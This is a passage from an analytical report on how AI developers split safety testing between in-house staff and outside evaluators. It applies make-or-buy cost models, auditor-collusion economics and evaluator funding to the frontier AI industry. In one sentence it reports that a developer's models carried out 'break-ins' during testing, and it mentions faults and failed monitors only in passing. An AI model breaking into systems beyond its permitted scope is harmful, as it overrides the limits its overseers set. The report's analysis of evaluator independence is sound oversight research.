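The letters m and b stand for basic costs that do not depend on volume, including the overheads of managing staff or dealing with a supplier. The k terms represent complementarity, meaning that in-house work becomes cheaper as the company buys more, and bought work becomes cheaper as the company does more in-house. The i and e terms make each kind of work more expensive as the company uses more of it.

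To get the total cost, multiply each average cost by its share and add the two. The two k terms merge, so write k for their sum:

Total cost = mx + by − kxy + (i/2)x² + (e/2)y²

Now write t for b − m, the basic cost advantage of in-house work, and replace y with 1 − x. Moving a little more work in-house changes the total cost at this rate:

(2k + i + e)x − (t + k + e)

While this is negative, the company saves money by moving work in-house. The cheapest mixture is the point at which it reaches zero:

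x = (t + k + e) / (2k + i + e)

This gives a share between 0 and 1 only if −(k + e) < t < k + i. If t is above that range, the company does everything itself, and if t is below it, the company buys everything. If k, i and e are all zero, the range disappears and the model gives Williamson's answer, which is to use whichever form is cheaper.

In an invented example, a year's testing has a basic cost of $10 million in-house and $12 million outside. In units of $10 million, m is 1, b is 1.2 and t is 0.2. Let k be 0.5, i be 0.4 and e be 0.6. The best in-house share is then 1.3 divided by 2, or 65%. The total cost is about $10.8 million, compared with $12 million for doing everything in-house and $15 million for buying everything. The developer gives outsiders 35% of the work even though their basic cost is 20% higher.

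Suppose outside testing becomes more expensive, perhaps because evaluators need more supervision and tighter security, and t rises to 0.5. The in-house share rises to 80%, but the company still buys some testing. Without complementarity, the same increase would lead it to do all its testing in-house.

| In-house advantage (t) | Complementarity (k) | Band in which mixing is cheapest | Best in-house share | Extra cost of dropping outsiders |
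|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | −1.1 to 0.9 | 65% | $1.2 million |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.1 to 0.9 | 80% | $0.4 million |
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.6 to 0.4 | 80% | $0.2 million |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.6 to 0.4 | 100% | None |

Complementarity therefore widens the band and makes the company respond less to a change in cost. The rise in t moves the in-house share by 15 percentage points when k is 0.5, but would move it by 30 when k is 0, which is enough to take it past 100%. The split may still be uneven. Puranam and colleagues note that a company might make 10% of an input to learn how to manage the suppliers of the other 90%, and gain nothing more by making half.

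A company can also have reason to mix without any complementarity, as the third row shows, because in-house costs (i) and outside costs (e) each rise as the company relies more on that form. Puranam and colleagues attribute rising in-house costs to coordination problems, weaker incentives in large groups, and staff who sit idle when demand falls. Idle staff seem especially relevant to AI developers, since testing peaks before a launch. Outside costs can rise because the company has to coordinate more suppliers, or because promises, employment contracts or regulations make it hard to close the in-house unit. A developer that has publicly committed to having its own safety team would face this difficulty. Giving outside evaluators a larger share of the work also increases the number of people who could leak something.

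Sako and colleagues found that Fortune 500 companies with fewer, steadier and more broadly capable law firms outsourced more of their legal work, probably because they spent less on finding, instructing and supervising them. But companies whose law firms were both few and long-standing did more work in-house, apparently to avoid depending on those firms too much. If AI evaluation follows the same pattern, a developer that relies on METR for most of its outside review will want to keep a capable internal team.

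The sign of k is uncertain. Puranam and colleagues assume that in-house and outside work help each other, but they acknowledge that outside work could instead demotivate the staff, which would make k negative. With k at −0.3 and the other original numbers unchanged, the band runs only from −0.3 to 0.1, and the developer in the example would do everything itself. In assurance, k could be negative if each side relaxes because it expects the other to catch the problem. The misunderstanding with Irregular that Anthropic blamed for its models' break-ins looks like a case of this. But METR's questions led Anthropic to correct its own account of Claude's training, which is the kind of help that makes k positive.

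### When a threat to switch is believable

Two of the reasons for mixing also conflict in this model. A company that benefits greatly from using both forms would lose a lot by dropping one, so its threat to do so is not very convincing. In the example, dropping outsiders costs the developer $1.2 million a year when k is 0.5, but only $0.2 million when k is 0. Mols and Bigio Schnaider prove this result in general with the same cost equations, and conclude that complementarity makes mixing efficient but weakens it as a safeguard against a supplier.

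Depending on an outside supplier is bad for an ordinary buyer. But a developer's dependence on an outside evaluator could be good for anyone relying on that evaluator, because the evaluator is freer to report an unwelcome finding if the developer can't easily do without it.

Mols and Bigio Schnaider also let the supplier add a mark-up to its price. In the example, the mark-up that earns the supplier most is 0.35, or $3.5 million for a full year's testing, and it cuts the outside share from 35% to 17.5%. An evaluator that takes no fee, as METR says it does for risk assessments, could still ask for access or publication rights in return. If the developer finds those rights burdensome to grant, the evaluator faces a similar trade-off, because better terms may mean less work.

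### Are they really the same service?

Puranam and colleagues recount a much simpler explanation, which Williamson gave in 1985. He argued that a company that seems to make and buy the same thing is usually making one thing and buying another, and that the one it makes will turn out to need more specialized assets.

He and Nickerson (2006) studied American haulage firms, which use both employees and outside drivers, often for trips of similar length with similar loads. Depending on where a trip ends, the lorry may have to drive back empty, which can wipe out the profit. The firms gave trips that began and ended at their own depots to employees and the rest to outside drivers. Once He and Nickerson allowed for this difference, the firms no longer appeared to use both for the same kind of trip. According to Krzeminska and colleagues, a 2001 study of drug companies by Azoulay and Henderson found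 employees and contractors doing exactly the same activities, yet the companies tended to keep knowledge-intensive projects in-house and contract out data-intensive ones.

The objection applies strongly to AI developers. Some of their division of work follows Williamson's rule closely. For example, OpenAI keeps the test based on its own failed experiments in-house. More importantly, outside evaluators sell independence, which a developer can't produce in-house. If developers make information and buy credibility, they are obtaining two different services, each in the only sensible way, and the value of k doesn't affect the choice.

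Most studies of companies that both make and buy also concern a buyer that wants to monitor its supplier. For instance, *Make, Buy, and Ally* (Tong, Wilhelm and Wang, 2025) found that a company's own practices and sourcing strategy can help reduce social and environmental risks at its suppliers. In AI assurance, the public wants the supplier to monitor the developer that hires it. The developer may want that service much less than a manufacturer wants a way to judge its suppliers.

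Puranam and colleagues reply to Williamson that researchers have documented too many cases of nearly identical inputs to dismiss them all. Krzeminska and colleagues' answer is more useful for assurance. They treat sameness as a matter of degree, asking how easily one input could replace the other, and point out that this depends on the use. Swapping a V8 engine for a V6 makes little difference to most buyers of a luxury saloon but would matter a great deal in a sports car.

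An in-house evaluation could replace an outside one for some readers but not for others. An engineer who had to fix the fault in GPT-6.2 Astra would not have cared whether SecureBio or an employee had found it, but an insurer would. Employees could therefore have done some of the work in the outside evaluation, but could not have provided all of the assurance it gave.

What a developer gets from an outside evaluation depends on the evaluator's right to publish. Without that right, the developer gets mostly fault-finding, and the evaluator competes with the developer's own staff on cost and skill. A developer that heavily restricts publication is therefore buying a service it could more easily bring in-house.

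### What is left of the model

The model still applies to fault-finding, where employees and outsiders can replace each other to some extent. It explains why a developer may keep using outsiders even when in-house work is moderately cheaper, and why the choice depends so much on whether the two groups help each other. A developer could get some evidence of this by recording how often outside findings led its staff to change their own tests, and how often the staff's knowledge improved the outside tests.

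The model only finds the cheapest way to get a fixed amount of work done, so credibility has to be added separately. One rough way is to subtract its value from the cost of outside work. Suppose customers and insurers trust outside testing enough to make a full year of it worth an extra $4 million to the developer. In the original example, t falls from 0.2 to −0.2 and the outside share rises from 35% to 55%, then returns to 35% if people stop caring who did the tests. But when outside work is more expensive and there is no complementarity, the outside share is 30% with credibility and zero without it, so the arrangement lasts only as long as somebody demands that credibility.

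Even this version probably overstates how much outside testing credibility can justify, because it assumes that doubling the testing doubles the trust it earns. An insurer might be satisfied with one thorough review and ignore any others.

Nobody can yet put real numbers into the equations, because testing has no common unit. It is unclear, for example, how to compare eleven weeks of interviews and document review by METR with a million automated prompts run by OpenAI. The model also assumes a single decision-maker who knows all the costs, while a developer's safety staff and its product managers may disagree about what an outside finding is worth. Finally, the model doesn't account for dishonesty, because it counts every unit of work the same whether the checker reported the fault or agreed to keep quiet about it.

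## Why use both inside and outside auditors when either might collude?

Economic research on auditors who collude with the people they check goes back to *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper published as a journal article in 1986. Tirole's model has three parties. A principal, such as the owner of a firm, wants the firm run well. An agent, such as its manager, knows something about the business that the principal doesn't. A supervisor, such as an auditor, can find out what the agent knows and report it. Tirole examined what happens when the agent can bribe the supervisor to hide bad news, whereas economists had mostly treated supervisors as measuring instruments. He argued that such collusion can considerably reduce both supervision and communication within an organisation. Here too, the applications to AI are inferences.

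### The price of preventing a bribe

*A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing* (Suzuki, 2011) gives a simple version of the problem. A firm's profit depends on the manager's ability and effort, and only the manager knows his ability. An able manager can pretend to be mediocre, hit an easy target with little effort and keep the benefit, which economists call an information rent. The owner therefore hires an auditor, who sometimes finds proof of the manager's ability. The auditor can hide this proof but cannot fake it.

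Suppose the rent is worth 10 and the auditor finds proof 60% of the time. With an honest auditor, the owner pays the rent only in the other 40% of cases, so the expected cost falls from 10 to 4. But a manager who is about to lose 10 will pay up to 10 for silence. Suzuki allows for bribes to lose some of their value because they are awkward to arrange. If they lose half, the auditor gains at most 5 from a bribe, so the owner has to offer a reward of 5 for proof. Nobody then pays a bribe, but the owner's expected cost rises from 4 to 7. If bribes lose no value, the reward has to be 10, and the auditor saves the owner nothing.

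### Free insiders and honest outsiders

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) models shareholders who can use internal and external auditors to find out what a manager is hiding. The shareholders reward or punish the manager based on the auditors' reports. Even an honest auditor is sometimes wrong, which gives a dishonest one an excuse for a false report. The model assumes that internal auditors are free but may collude with the manager, while external auditors cost money but never collude.

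Shareholders who use only internal auditors have to outbid the manager's bribes, while those who use only external auditors pay for every audit. It can be cheaper to have internal auditors do the regular work and an external auditor check often enough to make a cover-up risky. Kofman and Lawarrée found that the best contract "may specify random external audits", which does not imply that every firm should use both. They also found that auditors are useful only if they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose.

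Harsher punishments also make collusion more expensive to prevent, because a manager will offer the auditor a bigger bribe to avoid punishment. This counts against the common argument in economics that severe punishments let a principal save money on inspections. Kofman and Lawarrée found that maximum deterrence is undesirable even if punishments have no upper limit and auditing is free.

### A worked example

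This example uses invented numbers and is much simpler than Kofman and Lawarrée's model. An internal auditor has found a fault. If she reports it, the manager loses 10. If they cover it up, an outside auditor checks with probability q, and a check always exposes them. If they are exposed, the manager still loses 10 and the internal auditor loses 30.

The manager and the auditor will arrange a cover-up only if it leaves them better off together, because the manager can then compensate the auditor for her risk. Honest reporting costs them 10 between them, while a cover-up costs them 40 with probability q, or 40q on average. If q is 0.1, the average is 4. The auditor wants a bribe of at least 3 to offset her risk and the manager will pay up to 9, so they can agree. If q is 0.25, she wants at least 7.5, which is the most he will pay. If the outsider checks more often than that, no bribe suits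 them both.

If the shareholders pay the internal auditor 4 for reporting a fault, honesty costs the pair only 6, and the threshold falls to 6/40, or 0.15.

| Change to the example | Probability of an outside check at which collusion stops paying |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
| Internal auditor gets 4 for reporting the fault | 0.15 |
| Internal auditor loses 60 if exposed, instead of 30 | 0.14 |
| Manager loses 20 instead of 10, however the fault comes out | 0.40 |
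| Manager loses 10 for a reported fault but 20 for an exposed cover-up | 0.20 |

Doubling the punishment for a fault means outsiders have to check much more often, while adding punishment for hiding the fault lets them check less often. A board or regulator that wants honest internal reports from an AI developer should therefore punish concealing a test result more than getting a bad one.

Whether the reward is worth paying depends on how common faults are. Suppose an outside check costs 20 and happens only after the internal auditor reports no fault. If one project in ten has a fault, the shareholders spend an average of 4.5 per project without the reward and 3.1 with it. If half the projects have faults, they spend 2.5 without the reward and 3.5 with it, because they pay it more often. Having the outside auditor check every project would cost 20 per project.

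This all assumes that the shareholders will actually send the outside auditor. If the policy works, outside checks never find a cover-up, so each one looks like a waste of money. Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) studied a principal who cannot commit to auditing in advance. They found that an auditor can be useless if the agent can compromise the auditor's independence fairly easily, and that even very stiff penalties for fraud don't solve the problem. They concluded that this creates a demand for independent external auditors.

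A legal requirement such as Illinois's annual audit would stop AI developers from quietly dropping the checks. But neither that audit nor a pre-launch test is random, and a company that knows what an outsider will examine can hide its problems elsewhere. An embedded evaluator such as METR comes closer to a random check, because staff can't predict which document it will open next.

### Outsiders who can collude too

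Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) later dropped the assumption that some auditors never collude. *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* shows that a principal can still get the truth by setting two corruptible auditors against each other. Both auditors see the truth, hold proof of it, and report at the same time. If their reports differ, the principal rewards the auditor who presented proof and punishes the other.

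Suppose again that the manager has 10 to protect, so he can offer each auditor a bribe of at most 5. If an auditor expects the other to tell the truth, a punishment of 6 for lying outweighs the bribe. If he expects the other to lie, a reward of 6 for telling the truth outweighs it. Each therefore tells the truth whatever the other does, and the principal never has to pay the reward because nobody lies.

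Two auditors cost twice as much as one, so Kofman and Lawarrée asked whether the principal could send a second auditor only some of the time. A large enough punishment makes up for rare checks when the outsider is honest, but it might not when either auditor could collude. Suppose the principal sends a second auditor after a quarter of clean reports, and auditors don't know whether a colleague has already checked. If each believes the other is honest, a punishment of 30 deters them from taking any bribe below 7.5.

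But if each auditor expects the other to take the bribe, nobody expects to be exposed, and the size of the punishment stops mattering. An auditor who accepts gives up only a one-in-five chance at the reward, which they could claim only if they had arrived after a colleague who lied. Even if the reward is 10, the highest Kofman and Lawarrée allow, that chance is worth only 2, while the manager can afford to offer each auditor up to 8. Collusion can therefore survive even if the punishment is a million. Kofman and Lawarrée expect it to survive because the manager and both auditors are better off colluding.

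Always telling the later auditor about the earlier audit doesn't help either. The later auditor will demand a bribe as large as the reward, but the earlier one will accept almost nothing, so the manager can afford both. Kofman and Lawarrée's solution is to tell the later auditor only sometimes, without letting the manager know which auditors are informed. An informed auditor knows that a colleague has lied and will demand a bribe as large as the reward to stay quiet. The manager can't profitably pay every auditor that much, and therefore risks exposure. If the principal informs the later auditor half the time, their formulas imply that a reward of 9 and a punishment above 61 would prevent collusion. With an outsider who never colludes, a punishment of 30 was enough without any reward.

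This scheme would be hard to copy in AI assurance. Kofman and Lawarrée note that the auditors must not communicate, which they consider realistic when the principal can choose from a very large pool. They also note that collusion is more likely when the same people deal with each other repeatedly. Frontier AI has only a few evaluators, and they work with the same few developers release after release. Under the scheme, any disagreement also counts as proof that somebody lied. But Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute probably differed over GPT-6.2 Astra because they ran different tests. A rule that punished whichever evaluator reported less danger would often punish honest work.

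The basic idea may be more useful inside a company. Kofman and Lawarrée suggest it for organisations that can't give outsiders access, such as the US tax authority, which is not allowed to show tax returns to outside investigators. AI developers keep some material, such as model architecture, from most outside evaluators. Two internal teams could each review that material without seeing the other's conclusions.

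A principal might also tolerate some collusion. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996), some auditors are honest and some are not, and the principal can't tell which. To prevent collusion, the principal has to reward both kinds for refusing a bribe. If nine auditors in ten are honest and the reward is 10, the principal pays 100 for every ten faults reported, even though nine of those reports would have been made without a reward. Tolerating the occasional bribe may be cheaper, although it weakens deterrence. Vafaï (2015), in *La collusion dans les firmes*, added the possibility that the principal colludes with the supervisor and concluded instead that the firm does best to deter every form of collusion. The case for tolerance also looks weak for frontier AI, because a single hidden fault could let somebody build a weapon.

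### Who is the principal at an AI developer?

In the basic models, the principal chooses the auditors, reads their reports, and sets the rewards and punishments. No single party does all of this for an AI developer, and who might be colluding against whom depends on which party is treated as the principal.

For fault-finding, the principal can be the company's leaders, the agent a product team that wants to launch, and the supervisors the safety staff and outside testers. Acemoglu (1994), in *Monitoring and Collusion*, describes a manager somewhat like this product team, an "empire builder" who wants every project to continue and always reports that it is going well. In his model, an honest auditor is worth the chance that a project is bad, times the chance that the auditor notices, times the saving from stopping it. If a fifth of projects are bad, the auditor catches three-quarters of them,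 and stopping one saves shareholders $40 million, the auditor is worth $6 million per project.

That figure leaves out everyone who doesn't own shares. If each bad project would also do $400 million of damage to other people, an honest auditor is worth $66 million to everyone combined, but shareholders looking only at their own returns won't pay more than $6 million. So they would buy less auditing than the public needs, even if no auditor colluded.

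A company's board is supposed to look after shareholders, but *Misreporting, Optimal Incentives, and Auditing* models a board that tacitly colludes with top management at the expense of shareholders and outside investors. In the model, whether the company overstates its profits depends mainly on how much the managers lose by the deception, what incentives and punishments the board faces, and how independent the external auditors are. If an AI developer's board behaved like this, it would want to hide the problems that internal auditors reported to it.

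If the public is the principal, the whole company is the agent, and it has chosen its own supervisors, both staff and contracted evaluators. Governments can act for the public, and the European Commission fits the role best because it can appoint its own experts and impose fines. But the company also answers to other governments, its investors and its customers. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) showed that when several principals separately try to influence the same agent, the agent may make an inefficient choice. For instance, an investor might reward a developer for launching quickly while a regulator penalises it for cutting tests short.

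### When the company picks both auditors

The worked example depended on an outside auditor that always exposed a cover-up. Suppose the outside auditor wants the company to invite it back, and speaks up only 40% of the time. If it checks half of the clean reports, the internal auditor and the manager face only a 20% chance of exposure, and a cover-up becomes worthwhile again. The outside auditor would have to check 62.5% of those reports to restore the 25% chance needed to deter a cover-up. If it speaks up less than a quarter of the time, even checking every report isn't enough, and the only remedies are a more independent outside auditor or different rewards and penalties.

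A company that picks its auditors can also decide how often they come and what they look at. Acemoglu acknowledges that in practice managers hire the auditors, but he models them as if shareholders did. He justifies this by arguing that shareholders would refuse to employ a manager, or would shut down the project, if the manager hired no auditor or gave the auditor a contract that invited collusion. This argument holds only if shareholders can see the contract and withdraw. Customers of an AI developer can buy from another company but rarely see the terms on which evaluators work, and people whom a dangerous model might harm have no way to withdraw.

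### Pressure without a bribe

An evaluator can have a reason to keep quiet without anyone offering money. An employee may want a promotion, feel loyal to colleagues or fear dismissal, and an outside evaluator may worry about losing access to the next model.

Acemoglu's paper is the most useful here because its main model explains how collusion can arise even when the manager and auditor cannot make an enforceable side deal. The auditor hides information to keep a valuable job. This happens only if the manager's threat to fire her is believable and shareholders don't treat her departure as a sign that something is wrong. Acemoglu therefore expects more collusion where auditors face little competition, which makes each job more valuable, and where they also do other work for the firm, which gives the manager innocent reasons to dismiss them.

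METR's access to Anthropic is valuable in this sense even without payment, because nobody else has the same access. But the arrangement is so public that people would notice if Anthropic ended it. Fewer would notice if a developer didn't invite a smaller evaluator to test its next model, and the developer could easily blame the schedule. Requiring developers to disclose when and why they stop using an evaluator would make the threat of dropping one less effective.

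Acemoglu also finds that a flat fee with legal penalties for the auditor controls this kind of collusion better than bonuses do. Bonuses make the job more valuable, so the auditor has more to lose by annoying the manager. The Illinois rule on auditors' pay comes close to a flat fee, and removal from California's planned register could serve as a penalty.

Penalties for hiding a finding won't help if the evaluator has agreed in advance not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cases in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. In AI assurance, an evaluator might similarly accept a narrow scope to keep a developer happy. Every sentence of its report could be accurate, and outsiders would be unable to tell this scope from one that both sides narrowed for lack of time or to protect secrets.

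The comparison with bribery also fails in some respects. A manager pays a bribe out of what he stands to lose, which limits its size. A developer may lose very little by withdrawing an evaluator's access, or even save itself some trouble, while seriously harming the evaluator. A reward for speaking out that matched the developer's gain from a cover-up could therefore be far too small to make up for the evaluator's losses.

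Loyalty can make collusion more or less likely. An engineer who is loyal to her team might keep quiet about a failed monitor, while one who cares more about safety might report it even if she lost her job. An evaluator also needs a reputation for honesty, or its reports won't persuade anyone. METR has published its disagreements with Anthropic and still gained more access, which suggests that critical evaluators don't always lose access.

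The biggest difference between bribery and bias from a friendly relationship is that people who take a bribe know what they are doing. *A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information* distinguishes hard information, such as the results of an experiment, from soft information, such as a subjective assessment. A test score is hard information, so an evaluator would have to suppress it deliberately. But an evaluator who likes the developer's staff and hopes to work with them again might sincerely judge a risk to be "low" that a stranger would have called "moderate". The threat of punishment does little to correct a sincere opinion. A second evaluator with no relationship to the developer might correct it, but only if the developer shows them the same evidence.

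## Who pays outside evaluators, and does payment bias them?

The best evidence on whether payment biases auditors comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many of the state's dirtier plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant picks and pays its own auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe an experiment they ran with the state regulator on 473 plants. They changed the audit terms for about half of the plants, chosen at random, and compared the two groups over two years.

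The old system produced very poor information. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. At the lower price, many auditors probably skipped some measurements. Near the end of the experiment, engineers from independent colleges repeated some readings without warning. Under the old system, auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but the engineers found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. Many of these were just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract the regulator's attention.

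Under the reform, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit. Engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

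False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the reformed plants, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting more honest firms. Average emissions at the reformed plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Some auditors still understated pollution. For suspended particles, 39% of auditors' readings at reformed plants were in the band just under the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

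The experiment introduced all four parts together, so it cannot show what central payment would have achieved without random assignment, or what either would have achieved without the repeat checks. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the second-year bonuses helped independently. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody checked the readings, a plant could secretly pay the auditor and undo the effect of a generous flat fee. Repeat checks would do little if the plant still chose its auditor, because auditors could still win business by being known as lenient.

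The Gujarat experiment is therefore weak evidence for pooled funding without the other reforms. It is better evidence about which safeguards fail, since the old system already made auditors renew their certification every two years, barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and threatened to decertify auditors who cheated.

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors, and AI assurance differs from pollution auditing in two ways. A second engineer can repeat a pollution reading, and a second evaluator could rerun a test of an AI model, but nobody can take another measurement to check METR's judgement that a risk is "very low". The regulator in Gujarat also acted on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten. Honest reports about an AI model may change much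 less if nobody has the power to act on them.

### Future fees and the number of clients

An auditor paid a flat fee for this year's audit still has an incentive to please the client, because it may also want next year's. Linda DeAngelo, an accounting scholar, analysed this problem in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981). A first audit is expensive because the auditor has to learn the client's business, and switching auditors is also costly for the client. The current auditor can therefore expect to earn more than its costs in later years, and the risk of losing that profit if the client leaves weakens its independence. But an auditor caught hiding a problem may lose its other clients too. The more clients it has, the more it risks by hiding a problem for one, so DeAngelo expected auditors with many clients to be more independent.

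Suppose each client is worth $1 million in future profit, and a client has a 50% chance of leaving if the auditor reports a problem. Reporting a problem then costs the auditor $500,000 on average. Suppose also that a cover-up has a 5% chance of exposure, after which every client leaves. An auditor with 40 clients would lose $2 million on average by covering up, so reporting the problem is more profitable. An auditor with four clients would lose only $200,000 on average, so covering up is more profitable unless the chance of exposure exceeds 12.5%.

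An evaluator that specialises in catastrophic risks from frontier models has only a handful of possible clients. Outsiders may also be unlikely to detect a biased evaluation, because much of the evidence is confidential. In an interview with CNBC (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the worry of an auditor with an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?"

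One proposed security measure could make this worse. Reuters reported in October that developers and evaluators were discussing ways to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A rule that covered only individual employees would do little harm, but one that covered whole organisations would limit each to one embedded client at a time, so it would lose far more if that client ended the arrangement.

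### The market for evaluators

METR avoids the problem of future fees by refusing fees and relying on donors. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. CNBC compares this with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. DeAngelo wrote about commercial auditors, but METR's donors may play a similar role to an auditor's other clients, since they might stop giving if they learned that METR had hidden a finding to please Anthropic.

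METR still gets things of value from developers, so refusing fees does not make an evaluator financially separate from the companies it checks. NPR reports that METR has disclosed that working with non-public models, and using AI products without paying for all the computing power, encourage "a cordial relationship" with the companies.

METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that a lack of talent rather than money was holding it back, according to Business Standard, even though it advertised salaries of up to $503,000. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and the $71 million could pay 50 people that top salary for nearly three years, before other costs. More money may eventually help attract and train evaluators, but it won't quickly produce people who can judge a frontier developer's research.

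The investigation of the Hugging Face breach suffered from this kind of shortage. Three researchers spent a total of six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers. Even an honest evaluator can miss things for this reason.

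The shortage also creates ties between evaluators and developers other than direct payment. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that people with the right skills may come from AI companies and still hold shares they cannot yet sell. They may also hope to work for a company they are assessing. An organisation that takes no money from developers would still need rules on its employees' shares and future jobs.

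Most evaluators are nonprofits, but investors have become interested in the field. Vals AI, a for-profit startup that tests how well models perform industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. It could sell to businesses that use AI as well as to the companies that build it, which would give it more possible clients than an evaluator of catastrophic risks.

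A for-profit evaluator's owners may also hope to sell the company. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is one of four organisations that OpenAI picked for its first embedded assessments in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of such a sale could influence an evaluator more than any fee. The risk is smaller here because Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who want to find faults in the models. It would be much greater if Goodfire were vouching for OpenAI's safety to the public.

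### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded evaluation, which is led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. If Anthropic spread $1 billion evenly, it would spend $200 million a year, nearly three times the total METR's donors committed in six months. Developer-funded evaluators could soon be much larger than those that refuse developers' money.

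Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025 they formed a joint business group to help other companies adopt Claude, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on the model. Stanciuc says no organisation uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on a larger scale than Accenture. A report that put businesses off Claude could therefore cost another part of Accenture money.

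Accenture had also announced a similar partnership with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). This probably weakens any reason to favour Anthropic, since a company that gave up Claude might hire Accenture to install OpenAI's models instead. But Accenture would still lose business if its findings made companies warier of frontier AI in general. Accenture also plans to evaluate other AI developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, so the same conflict could arise with them.

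DeAngelo's argument gives some support to choosing Accenture. Accenture has many clients outside AI and could lose their trust after a scandal at Anthropic. An evaluator with only a few AI clients has less to lose. This advantage is real, but Arthur Andersen's failure at Enron is a reason not to rely on it.

On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including the pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that the letter set three minimum conditions. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on its findings.

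Accenture appears to fail the second condition. The direct funding does not by itself breach the third, which allows a developer to pay for an evaluation if the fee does not depend on the result. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this condition may be too weak. A company can pay the full fee for a critical report and then give the next contract to someone else, without writing down that payment depended on the findings.

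Anthropic did not respond to NPR's request for comment on the story that raised the potential conflict. Accenture referred NPR to the two companies' press releases, which did not mention the conflict. Anthropic's announcement comes closest to a defence, but it came out on the same day as the letter and so was probably not written as a reply. In it, Anthropic acknowledged that no settled system existed for funding independent evaluation. It said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was important and urgent, but that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. It also presented Accenture's experience with business customers as an advantage for evaluating Claude.

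Urgency reasonably explains why Anthropic is paying, because a public fund could take years to set up and METR cannot hire fast enough to do everything. But it does not explain why the first embedded evaluator should be Accenture, which has a large business interest in Claude. Anthropic could partly address this by publishing how Accenture separates the evaluators' pay and promotion from the business group's sales.

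Anthropic also plans to use several evaluators under different funding arrangements until pooled or public money is available, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. This could help reveal bias, because if Accenture and METR assessed the same claim with the same evidence, readers could see whether the paid evaluator was more lenient. One comparison would prove little, since the two have different skills as well as different funders, but a pattern over several reports would be informative.

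### What the remedies would fix

Each proposed way of funding evaluators removes one source of bias and makes the evaluator dependent on somebody else.

| Remedy | Bias it reduces | New dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy on developers | Fear of losing one developer's fees | On the developers as a group, if they can cut or steer the fund |
| Assignment by a third party | Leniency in the hope of being rehired | On the body that makes the assignments |
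| Philanthropic money | Any need for developers' fees | On a few donors, who may have investments or strong views about AI |
| Public money | Any need for developers' fees | On government budgets and politics |
| Ban on other business | Fear of losing consulting or software sales | On evaluation fees, if developers still pay them |

Koivula and Tlaie offer the most detailed plan for a pooled levy. They propose that companies pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, and they estimate that each leading company would pay about $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and would select and pay the assessors, so no company could punish an unwelcome report by withholding a fee. The plan would also rotate assessors and give them a protected way to report interference.

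The levy's main strength is that it addresses how evaluators are selected as well as how they are paid. But the companies would still share an interest in lenient evaluators, and they could threaten to stop contributing if the levy were voluntary. A legal duty to pay would be safer. The proposed rate may also be too low. Even $50 million from each company is only a quarter of the $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to spend on average.

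Assignment by a third party would help most against the problem that DeAngelo identified, because an evaluator that doesn't need the developer to choose it again has much less reason to be lenient. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them wanted the work than the researchers needed. Assignment would be harder in frontier AI, which has only a few organisations in each specialty, and a biology evaluator shouldn't be assigned to a cybersecurity test. A third party could still choose among the few qualified evaluators and stop a developer from dropping the one that criticises it most.

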